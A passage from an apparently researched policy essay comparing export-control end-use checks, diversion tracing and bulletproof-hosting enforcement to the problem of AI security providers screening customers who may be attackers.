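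But the condition applies only to the listed tools. It could stop a company from selling intrusion software to an attacker, but not from patching the server the attacker runs it on. The exception also gives banks, insurers and civil medical institutions easier access in some countries. This is reasonable, since criminals often attack them, but it gives buyers a reason to falsely name a hospital as the end user, as Karni did with spark gaps.

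Sanctions depend on who the customer is, so they can cover any kind of work. The US Treasury added LockBit's leader to its sanctions list in May 2024, and US companies may not provide services to anyone on that list without permission. The ban would cover patches and backups, but only if the provider connects the customer to the listed person. Criminal law may also apply to a provider that knowingly helps an attacker who isn't on any list.

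BIS has recently moved closer to controlling a computing service. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A hardening job would use far too little computing power to trigger the rule, but the rule deals with two problems that security providers also have. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, it needs a licence for the new use. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among them, the way attackers spread a task over many accounts.

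### False alarms

Auditors have learned more about whom export screening misses than about whom it wrongly stops. In *Export Controls* (2006), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined a BIS watchlist of about 50,000 names and found that it omitted 147 parties that were known terrorists or had violated export controls. GAO also found at least 1,187 licence applications over eight years that included a party BIS's computer would not have screened. That averages about 150 a year, equivalent to roughly 1% of the almost 17,000 applications BIS processed in fiscal 2005.

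These are gaps in screening, and most of the unscreened people may have been harmless. GAO also found that BIS measured how quickly it handled the first steps of an application but not whether the system was achieving its purpose. A match with the watchlist led to closer review, not automatic refusal. Without a record of how many of those reviews cleared an honest party, nobody could calculate how often a match was right.

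A US court case about sanctions screening shows how badly name matching can fail. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report flagged his name as a possible match with the Treasury's sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021, covered 8,185 people whose files had carried such alerts over about seven months.

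That number can't be converted into a false-positive rate without the number of people TransUnion screened, and the rate may be different for company names. A security provider would repeat TransUnion's mistake if it refused customers based on a name match alone. It can easily avoid this by also checking dates of birth, which can distinguish people with the same name, or registration numbers, which can do the same for companies.

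Delay harms honest customers too. The US licensing process is meant to take no more than 90 days unless an agency appeals to the president. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while BIS said its workload had risen significantly in recent years. Longer waits are therefore likely, though this evidence doesn't measure them. A factory can often wait for a pump, but a clinic with an unpatched server may be hacked while it waits, so a security provider that pauses a job needs to resolve its doubts much faster than a licensing office does.

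Some export controls apply whether or not a particular buyer is under suspicion. BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and exempts only companies based in the United States. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the AI models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off all users, including honest ones, for about three weeks. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that users were about to regain access.

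Uncertainty can also make suppliers refuse work that the law allows. BIS (2024) tells banks that its end-user restrictions do not in themselves prevent a party from receiving financial services, but recommends that banks "heavily weigh" a customer's presence on a restricted list. A cautious bank may find it simpler to refuse the customer. BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) includes the question of whether a penetration tester needs a licence to travel to clients with testing software on a laptop. A tester who isn't sure of the answer may turn down the job.

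Penalties also encourage suppliers to refuse sales. A supplier that ignores a red flag may face prosecution, while one that turns away an honest customer usually loses only a sale. The customer bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so a supplier that considers only its own interests will refuse too often.

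## What inspections and tracing reveal about diverted goods

A signed certificate records what a buyer promised to do with an item. To find out whether buyers keep these promises, the US government sends officials to visit some of them abroad. It calls these visits end-use checks. Other investigators work backwards from goods that have already turned up in the wrong place, such as an Austrian sensor in a Russian drone, or from inconsistent customs records. None of the resulting numbers measures the share of goods that buyers divert.

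### From selection to follow-up

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) divides an end-use check into five steps. Specialists at the bureau search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk transactions and choose some to check. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy. At the site, the officer looks for the item, asks how the buyer is using it, collects evidence and recommends a rating. The specialist then writes up the result for a supervisor, who decides the final rating. The last step is follow-up, which depends on that rating.

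| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the buyer refused access or the business was not at its address | Put the buyer on the watch list and consider it for the published Unverified List |

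The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make the visit before or after the goods leave the United States, but it nearly always goes afterwards. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The other 97% could reveal a problem only after the buyer had the goods.

### Why 38 in 676 is not a diversion rate

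After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS began refusing licences to send a wide range of goods to Russia and Belarus. Its specialists therefore concentrated on buyers in other countries who might pass such goods on. According to the May audit, 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 related mainly to Russia or Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
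| 2022 | 143 (82%) | 2 (1%) | 29 (17%) | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 (80%) | 36 (7%) | 65 (13%) | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of these checks were "non-favorable", which it took as proof that the checks work. That figure combines unfavourable and unverified checks. It is a fair measure of how often a check failed to reassure the officer, but officers found signs of a violation in only 5.6% of the checks.

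Neither figure applies to exports in general, because the specialists looked for suspicious transactions. Suppose that buyers divert 1% of all shipments but 6% of those the specialists choose to check. The specialists would find about 40 cases in 676 checks. If they were less skilled at choosing, they might find only seven, even though the overall diversion rate was the same. The unfavourable share rose from 1% to 7% between the two years, but the ratings alone can't show whether buyers diverted more goods or BIS chose its targets better.

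The eight specialists the auditors interviewed used widely varying methods. Most did not say whether they followed the agency's targeting guidelines, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and in spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

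Because 94 checks were unverified, the share of violations among the 676 could be anywhere from 5.6%, if none of the 94 involved a violation, to 19.5%, if all of them did. A company that ignores letters and has no office at its stated address deserves suspicion, but it may have moved or closed. An unfavourable rating is also ambiguous, since it covers any breach of the export rules, including those where the buyer kept the goods.

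Some of the favourable ratings may also be wrong, and the audit can't show how many. The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavourable and unverified checks but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones, and they chose those 25 by judgement. They compared the ratings with the paperwork and did not repeat any visits. For 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed, the central system lacked shipping records or other evidence. In seven cases the specialists could not find any documents, not even the officer's report on the trip.

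Later prosecutions could show which suspicions were right, but they take years. BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus in the period and had closed only seven, too few for the auditors to assess.

### When nobody acts on the result

An inspection protects later suppliers only if they learn about it. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 26 led to a prompt entry on the watch list, 53 led to one at least 60 days later, and 15 led to none. One party went on the list 706 days after BIS closed the check.

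Parties on the watch list face closer screening of their later licence applications. If a buyer had refused to let an officer in, it could have applied again without that closer screening while its listing was delayed.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) found the same weakness in checks on exports to China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks there, while exporters recorded 9,349,553 exports. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports.

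The ratio makes coverage look worse than it was. BIS objected to a similar comparison in its reply to the May audit because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, carry little risk. The number of high-risk exports would be a better denominator, but neither audit gives it.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks (15%) were still open in the case system, including 23 for which no officer had made the visit. Those 23 checks involved goods worth about $1.75 million. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted them for a final rating, and half had been open for more than a year. As a result, 13 parties with unsatisfactory results were missing from the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

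BIS replied that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement, but agreed to monitor them better. BIS has few people to carry out the checks. In the period the May audit covers, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. GAO found no dedicated officers in regions at high risk of firearms diversion. In those regions, BIS may ask the Commerce Department's trade-promotion staff to inspect a firearms distributor, even if the same staff had earlier introduced that distributor to a US exporter. A security provider would create the same conflict of interest if it let a salesperson decide whether a customer had passed a check.

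### Blue Lantern

The State Department checks arms exports through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavourable, down from more than a third in fiscal 2024, according to summaries by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The two agencies count differently, so these rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 5.6% in the Russia audit. The most common reason for an unfavourable result in fiscal 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In another 20, officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. BIS would probably have rated most of these cases "unverified", so its combined figure of 19.5% is the closer comparison. The other leading reasons were derogatory information about a party (29 cases) and a lack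 of secure storage (five). The reasons add up to 118, but only about 95 cases (27% of 350) were unfavourable, so some evidently had more than one reason.

An unfavourable result is often far from proof that anyone diverted weapons. In fiscal 2022, 67 of 226 Blue Lantern checks (30%) were unfavourable, but the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports that the programme documented no actual or potential diversion and identified three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers. Even if those three count as diversion, they make up only 1.3% of checks.

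The regional figures are even less reliable as a guide to diversion. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in fiscal 2025, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks that State started that year, so a few cases can change its rate substantially.

Blue Lantern officials screen many names to choose a few checks. In fiscal 2025 they reviewed 173,514 matches with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and started just over 390 checks. The published totals don't include how many matches concerned the right party, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

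### Inspectors and dummy servers

A favourable visit can show only what was in the building that day, and a recent case suggests that even what inspectors see can be staged. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to illegally send servers containing Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. Fortune (2026) describes the servers as going through a front company in Southeast Asia.

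The indictment, as reported by Gizmodo, alleges that that company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and forwarded to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers to show Super Micro's compliance staff and US inspectors. The Stack reports that there were thousands of these non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded someone using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and dummies. These are allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

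If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the machines and read their serial numbers would have had good reason to give a favourable rating. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the replicas. An unannounced visit would also have helped, but BIS normally tells the company or its government in advance.

The case shows that a very large diversion can get past a supplier's own checks, but not what share of Nvidia's chips is diverted. Nvidia has changed its account. In December 2025 it called reports of such smuggling "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. A year later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Huang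 could be right about both the smuggling and the compliance, because a supplier can follow the rules and still be deceived by a buyer. Senators also asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Tracing a part back to its maker

A buyer can't use a staged visit to deceive investigators who already have the diverted item. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* traces a small motion sensor from a Geran-2, a Russian attack drone that came down in Ukraine in 2025 without exploding. Ukrainian military intelligence took the drone apart and found that the Austrian company ams-OSRAM had made the sensor. They dated the part to 2024, so it could not have come from stock that Russia bought before the invasion.

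Journalists then asked the sensor's maker, ams-OSRAM, where it had gone. Ams-OSRAM said it had delivered the sensor to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024, and that the sensor had then gone to a company in China, which ams-OSRAM considered the end user. The contract prohibited military use. The tracing ended with the Chinese company. Leaked Russian customs records show no deliveries of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024, so the sensor probably entered Russia inside a larger Chinese-made device. The Chinese company may have resold the sensor, or built it into a motor unit and sold that.

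This is strong evidence that the sensor went to a forbidden use, but weaker evidence about who was responsible. The company the maker considered the end user may simply have been making components.

A serial number makes the search more precise because investigators can use it to find the commercial documents, the distributor and the final customer, as CZ Defence's *Sanctions Aren't Working?* describes. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026) reports that one Dutch company's parts disappeared from the drones after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and law enforcement agencies. If so, tracing can close one supply channel. But the drones kept arriving, and parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan and elsewhere.

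Counts of recovered parts are a poor measure of the overall flow. TechRadar reports that Ukraine has found over 5,000 foreign-made components in more than 200 weapon systems. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in July 2026 that weapons fired at Kyiv and its region over six months had contained 35,000 foreign components. Those weapons included 5,700 drones, so they averaged about six parts each. Yet the two drones in the Kyiv Independent's investigation contained 112 and 294 foreign parts, so the figures evidently count different things.

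Investigators also can't tell what share of parts is diverted, because they examine only what they can recover from weapons and don't know how many similar parts went to honest buyers. A common chip may turn up often because its maker sells billions of them, even if only a tiny share is diverted.

### Gaps in customs records

Customs data cover far more trade than inspectors or weapons investigators can. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies exports from the EU and the UK to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods bound for them can travel through Russia.

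Chupilkin and colleagues compared exporters' and importers' records of the same trade. If Austria records €10 million of machine parts going to Armenia and Armenia records €6 million arriving from Austria, €4 million is missing. Delays and honest mistakes also cause gaps, so a gap proves little by itself. They therefore compared the gaps in three ways at once: before and after the sanctions, between these countries and the rest of the world, and between sanctioned and other goods.

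In an invented example, exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise from 100 to 180, while exports of other goods there rise from 100 to 140. In the rest of the world, the same two groups rise from 100 to 110 and from 100 to 105. The unexplained increase in sanctioned goods is

> (180 / 140) ÷ (110 / 105) ≈ 1.23

or about 23%. Dividing by the growth of other goods removes a general boom in Armenian trade, and dividing by the pattern elsewhere removes a worldwide rise in demand for the sanctioned products.

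In the real data, which run to the end of 2023, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20% to 45%. The two groups of goods had followed similar trends until the sanctions. About half of the abnormal trade never appeared in the destination countries' import records, which suggests it stayed in Russia. IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, found more direct evidence in Russian import declarations for sanctioned cargo that was nominally in transit. Many declarations were incomplete, so the outlet could not calculate an exact total.

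The rerouted trade was smaller than these percentages might suggest. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that it replaced about a tenth of the direct trade in sanctioned goods that Russia had lost. But in a later version of the study, *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) found that the replacement rate exceeded 50% for numerous products. An overall rate could therefore falsely reassure a supplier whose product was among those smugglers wanted most.

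*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that matter most to Russia's weapons industry. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the tracker uses its trading partners' figures. Russia's imports of these goods have fallen by more than half in value, and China's share has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75%. In 2025 Russia paid China roughly four times what China's other customers paid for these goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock don't claim that the controls caused the higher price, and Russia may be paying more partly because it buys better versions of the same products.

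*Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) estimates that about 67% of Russia's imports of these goods come from producers outside the countries that imposed controls, so they aren't diverted. Only about 16% are made in those countries and reach Russia through intermediaries elsewhere. Better end-use checks could reduce these diverted imports, but not the imports from outside producers. Similarly, checks by security providers can't stop attackers from hardening their own servers with a downloadable model.

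Diversion is also hard to distinguish from ordinary trade growth in customs data. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, links a country's imports of a product from the EU to its exports of the same product to Russia. A match shows that the two flows move together, but the country may be selling Russia its own version of the product. Diversion is hardest to identify in large trading centres. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that Hong Kong is re-exporting processors made elsewhere, but it normally imports so many that they can't attribute an increase to evasion.

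### What a later check on a server would look like

If the customer has agreed to a follow-up, a security provider could have its agent log in again and compare the server with a record from the first job. That record should include the running services, the open ports, the domain, and the kinds of machines that connected. Ordinary updates will change many files, so the agent should look for changes related to the server's purpose. The three export ratings would also work fairly well for these checks.

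| Rating | What the provider finds | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The services and connections still fit the declared use | Record the date and what the agent checked |
| Unfavourable | For example, new software that controls other people's computers | Ask the customer, and pause further work until the answer makes sense |
| Unverified | The agent cannot log in, or the server no longer exists | Contact the customer before accepting another job |

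Unverified results would probably be common among honest customers. Good security practice includes removing unneeded accounts, and the account the agent used for the first job is an obvious candidate. A provider that counted every lockout as a bad sign would penalise customers for following its advice. The provider could avoid some lockouts by agreeing in advance with the customer on a limited account that can list services but cannot open files.

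Software checks cost little enough that a provider could inspect every customer, which would remove the selection problem in the export figures, but customers could still stage what the agent sees. Super Micro's alleged smugglers needed thousands of physical replicas, whereas a customer can copy a clean server in minutes and let the agent inspect the copy. To test for this, the agent can put a random string on the machine it is inspecting and then request it through the server's public address. If the string comes back, that machine answers at least some of the public traffic. The customer could still route the provider's request to the clean copy and everyone else's to the real server.

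Inspections can also miss misuse because of when they happen. If a customer uses a server for attacks during one week, and the provider inspects it on one random day each month, even an inspector who never makes a mistake has only about a 23% chance (7 in 30) of looking during that week. More frequent checks would catch more misuse, but they would also produce more false alarms and reveal more about honest customers.

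### What a hardening job leaves behind

Tracing would start after police seize a command-and-control server and want to know who secured it. The server may contain firewall rules, update dates and logs of the agent's commands. These traces could show that someone hardened the server on a particular day. They would rarely identify the provider, because an agent like SHIELDS follows a public checklist, and anyone else who follows it will get similar settings.

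A provider could leave a job number on each server, somewhat like a serial number. But the customer has full control of the machine and can delete the number more easily than a smuggler can move a serial-number sticker. The provider's records are safer. If the provider keeps the server's address, the domain, the dates and a fingerprint of the final settings, an investigator can ask whether it worked on that machine. The dates are essential because a hosting company may give the same address to someone else a month later. The model developer's logs may also help, although they may not identify the customer.

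A match would show that the provider once secured the server, but not that criminals were already using it. The Austrian sensor travelled through Hong Kong and China before it reached a Russian factory, and at least some of those moves left commercial records. A server can change hands when its owner sells the password, or change purpose when the owner installs a new program. Neither involves a shipment, so there are no export and import records to compare. A thief can also take over an honest customer's server, in which case the customer has diverted nothing.

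Lawmakers have the same worry about advanced chips. Mollman notes that they fear Chinese companies could use restricted computing power remotely, without a chip crossing a border. An inspector could find every machine in the right place, switched on and with the right serial number, and still not know who was using it. To find out, the inspector would need the data centre's customer records. For a hardened server, the closest equivalent is the hosting company's record of who leases the machine, who pays for it and who has complained about it.

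## How hosting and website-protection companies handled attackers as customers

Hosting companies were renting servers to attackers, and website-protection companies were keeping attackers' sites online, long before AI agents could harden a server. These companies are a closer precedent for security providers than exporters are, because they sell a continuing service to customers who sign up online in minutes, and they can stop supplying it at any time. An exporter can't do that once the goods are delivered.

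### How a protective proxy shields a site

Cloudflare and similar companies sell the kind of proxy used in the server job. The site's owner changes the domain's public record to show the proxy company's address instead of the server's. Anyone who looks up the domain then sees only the proxy company, so complaints about the site go to that company. The hosting company may never hear about them unless the proxy company passes them on.

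Some of the customers for this protection sold attacks themselves. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) studied booters, websites that charge a fee to knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Their operators advertise them as tools for testing one's own network. All 15 booters that the researchers subscribed to used Cloudflare, which hid their hosting companies and protected them from attacks by rival booters. The researchers had picked sites with good reviews on criminal forums, so the share of all booters using Cloudflare may have been lower. Records from three booters listed more than 600,000 attacks, mostly on home connections and gaming servers.

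Karami and colleagues reported the booter sites to Cloudflare's abuse address on 21 June 2014 and had received no reply when they wrote their paper. The sites were easy to detect because they offered attacks on their own web pages, whereas a server that needs patching carries no such advertisement. The case is therefore better evidence of how a company responds to a report of an attacker than of whether it could have found the attacker alone.

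PayPal froze booters' accounts in response to the researchers' reports. Among 23 booters that had relied on PayPal, the average lifespan of an account fell from about eight days to about three after the reports began. The share of these booters that could take PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days, and later varied between 10% and 30%. Seven closed, and most of the others switched to Bitcoin or another payment method.

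Booters that switched to Bitcoin probably lost customers. At a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, fewer than 2% of registered users paid, compared with 15% and 23% at two that took PayPal. The Bitcoin-only booter had been in the news, though, so many of its users may have registered out of curiosity. PayPal had to keep watching for booters because they kept opening new accounts.

Police action against the websites had a shorter-lived effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined internet traffic around the FBI's takedown of 15 booter sites in December 2018 and found only a temporary drop in attacks. One booter was soon back under a new domain name.

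### The case for neutral service

In August 2022, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, and its head of public policy, Alissa Starzak, explained why the company keeps customers it dislikes. They compared its security services to a telephone line, arguing that a phone company does not disconnect people for saying vile things. They were more willing to remove material that Cloudflare itself hosted. They also wrote that after the company dropped one extremist site in 2017 and another in 2019, the number of authoritarian governments asking it to stop protecting human rights organisations rose sharply.

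Days later Cloudflare made another exception. ADL's *Bad Gateway* describes how the company ended its protection and domain-registration agreements with Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns. Prince said threats on the forum had become an immediate danger to human life.

The best argument for neutrality is that removing a site's protection lets whoever controls enough hacked computers decide whether it stays up. As ADL explains, anyone can flood an unprotected site with traffic until ordinary visitors can't get through. The target may be a newspaper or a minority group. Similarly, if a security provider refuses to harden an unpopular campaign group's server, the server stays unpatched, and the group's opponents may well be the first to discover that it is vulnerable.

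Many complaints also rest on poor evidence. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), examined a sample of automated copyright complaints, mostly to Google, and found that about one in 25 concerned the wrong material. The validity of nearly three in ten was in some doubt. Complaints about hacking are different, but they commonly make the mistake of blaming the owner of a hijacked site. Complaints are also easy to send, so a group's enemies can send hundreds.

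Other complaints deserve much more weight. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that the host Virtualine received complaints about one forum from authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia, and from a US child-protection centre. Prosecutors say Virtualine didn't end its service to that forum. The company had boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists".

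I don't think the argument for neutrality extends to booters or command-and-control servers. People object to these systems because of what they do to other computers, and a good complaint can include evidence of the harm, such as dated traffic records or a malware sample that contacts the server. The company can check that evidence without judging anyone's opinions. Protecting a booter also helps it force other people's websites offline, the harm that neutral protection is supposed to prevent. Kiwi Farms is a harder case because the danger came from what people wrote.

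### Abuse-tolerant hosts inside ordinary networks

Bulletproof hosts used to run their own networks, which other companies could block entirely while losing little legitimate traffic. Many of these hosts then began reselling servers from legitimate companies, because blocking those companies' entire networks would also cut off honest customers.

Alrwais, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, tested how hard it was to become a hosting reseller. They applied to two hosting companies with a false name, a false address and a working phone number. One company confirmed the number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers from both, for $79 and $215 a month. Many such companies also left their resellers to handle complaints, so a complaint about a criminal reseller could end up with that reseller.

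The researchers then built a classifier to find the blocks of internet addresses that such resellers control. It used 14 features, including the age of a block, how quickly its websites came and went, and the reputation of the surrounding network. On a test set of 891 malicious and 818 mostly clean blocks, it caught 98% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the others. Only 1.5% of its flags were wrong, but more than half of the test blocks were malicious. If only 1 in 100 had been malicious, about 62% of the flags would have been wrong at the same error rates.

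The classifier did much worse on harder cases. The researchers had bought hosting from criminal services in 21 address blocks, and the classifier flagged only a third of those blocks. Some may have had mostly honest customers, since one criminal customer does not make a whole block malicious. The classifier also flagged 48 of the 112 blocks that the researchers had labelled clean. All 48 belonged to one cloud company that had held them since 1997, long enough to have rented to some bad customers.

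The classifier was also slow. Blocks that it did not detect in the first set of records took an average of 130 days to show enough activity for detection. Data centres that moved blocks between customers kept them with the same customer for an average of 121 days, so a criminal reseller could often be gone before its block was detected. In three of the researchers' purchases, the criminal host moved the researchers to new addresses when the old ones appeared on a blocklist.

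### What the seized records of MaxiDed show

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than seven years of its orders, payments and customer messages.

MaxiDed turned out to be a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, usually listing the abuse they would tolerate. MaxiDed took a 20% fee, and customers never learned that the merchants existed. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, and most merchants seem to have bought them like any retail customer, without a reseller agreement. The hosting company's customer was therefore the merchant, who was two steps away from the person using the server.

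| Question | What outsiders could find | What the seized records contained |
|---|---|---|
| Who rented the server? | Address records named a company below the host for 24% of sampled servers, and never named MaxiDed | The customer's account, the order and the merchant |
| What was it for? | In 2016 and 2017 no blocklist in the study flagged more than 9% of the addresses | The abuse that the package allowed, and what customers said they were running |
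| Did the host know? | Its advertisements, and complaints it ignored | Staff discussing attacks with customers |
| Was it profitable? | Reports of high prices | About $280,000 in profit over seven years, before staff costs |

The messages between MaxiDed's staff and its customers are the best evidence that the staff knew about the abuse. One customer told them that a server had been running command-and-control software and a tool for flooding attacks, and asked them to reinstall the operating system, which they did. Reinstalling a system is ordinary recovery work, much like the last task on the clinic's list, and an outsider who watched only the technical steps would have seen nothing wrong. Another customer, whose server was offline after complaints, had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get it back.

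Even with the company's own records, the researchers could not sort all the customers into honest and dishonest. About 34% of the 6,782 paying customers never bought a package that allowed abuse. Some of them were probably honest, but others abused the ordinary packages, which were cheaper. Suspensions did not separate the groups well either. Hosting companies cut off 16% of ordinary servers early, compared with 15% to 23% of servers in the abuse-tolerant categories. A past suspension is therefore weak grounds for refusing a customer, though it is a reason to ask what happened.

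The records do not show what the 394 hosting companies knew, and they leave out MaxiDed's live chats, which its servers did not store. They also come from a single host that police had caught.

Modest checks might still hurt a business like MaxiDed, which typically charged only 40% to 54% more for servers that allowed abuse and lost money in 2017. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that slightly higher costs might have made it unsustainable. But MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing service, which earned more than $4 million in profit and used MaxiDed's servers without paying. They might have kept MaxiDed open at a loss just to support that service.

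Most of MaxiDed's customers managed the risk of suspension by renting for short periods. Servers that allowed the riskiest activities were typically leased for a month, and customers whose servers went down early lost a median of six days. An attacker who expects to discard a server that soon has little reason to pay for hardening. Security providers can probably expect more interest from attackers with machines they want to keep, such as the control panel behind a set of disposable servers.

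### Sanctions and where the customers went

Since 2025 governments have made more use of sanctions against bulletproof hosts, which should cut the hosts off from servers, network connections and payments.

The EU sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a hosting company it linked to Russian information warfare, on 20 May 2025. Press reports had given the owners about 12 days' warning, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). By 16 May they had moved Stark's network registration to a new company (webhosting.today, 2026). Nine days after the sanctions, the business announced a new name under a Dutch company, WorkTitans.

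The successor was thus inside the EU, and a supplier that checked only its name against the sanctions list would have found no match. Checking who had previously held its addresses would have worked better, since several security companies traced the transfer that way. Recorded Future (2025) concluded that regional sanctions alone were not enough. Daily Security Review's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Stark Industries Servers, Arrests Two* reports that Dutch investigators seized 800 servers from WorkTitans about a year after the sanctions.

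The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, in July 2025 for serving ransomware groups and data thieves (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). By November it had also sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025).

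The best figures on customers concern Alexander Volosovik, whose company Media Land came under US, British and Australian sanctions on the same day as Hypercore. His hosting service was still running five months later. Then, in April 2026, he disappeared from the criminal forums, and a Russian court record showed that he was under house arrest in a financial case. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) followed 2,240 of his customers' domains:

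- 801 were no longer active in June. Some of these would have gone anyway, because criminals abandon phishing domains quickly.
- 1,156 were still active on servers that Intel 471 linked to Volosovik.
- 283 were active elsewhere, including 84 at Cloudflare, more than at any other new host.

Some customers who left a criminal host moved to Cloudflare, one of the best-known companies in the business. Intel 471 stresses that this is not evidence that Cloudflare knowingly helped them. A domain's recent departure from a sanctioned host is a useful red flag for a security provider, although an honest customer would have had even more reason to leave than a criminal one.

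Sanctions can also close a host whose customers are mostly innocent. Autistici/Inventati was an Italian web and email host popular with activists. In 2026 the US government designated it a terrorist organisation for supporting the anti-fascist movement known as antifa. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the host then lost its .org domain name, its Italian bank froze its account, and on 6 September it announced that it was closing after 25 years. Thousands of websites closed with it. No court had ordered any of this, and police had arrested nobody.

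Whittaker is a critic of the policy, and the case does not involve hacking. Even so, a US security provider would have had to drop Autistici/Inventati just as it would have to drop Media Land. A sanctions match determines whether the provider may legally serve a customer, but it is much weaker evidence that the customer attacks other people's computers. The provider should record sanctions matches separately from evidence of attacks, especially if it shares its records with other companies.

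### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

CISA and its partners published *Bulletproof Defense*, a set of voluntary recommendations, on the day of the November 2025 sanctions. It advises internet providers to collect and verify information about new customers, because criminal hosts often sign up with temporary email addresses and phone numbers. It also suggests filters against malicious addresses that customers can opt out of.

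In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses used to reach the account, and find out who ultimately owned a corporate customer. The department could have exempted companies with good programmes against abuse. A separate part of the proposal would have required reports on foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

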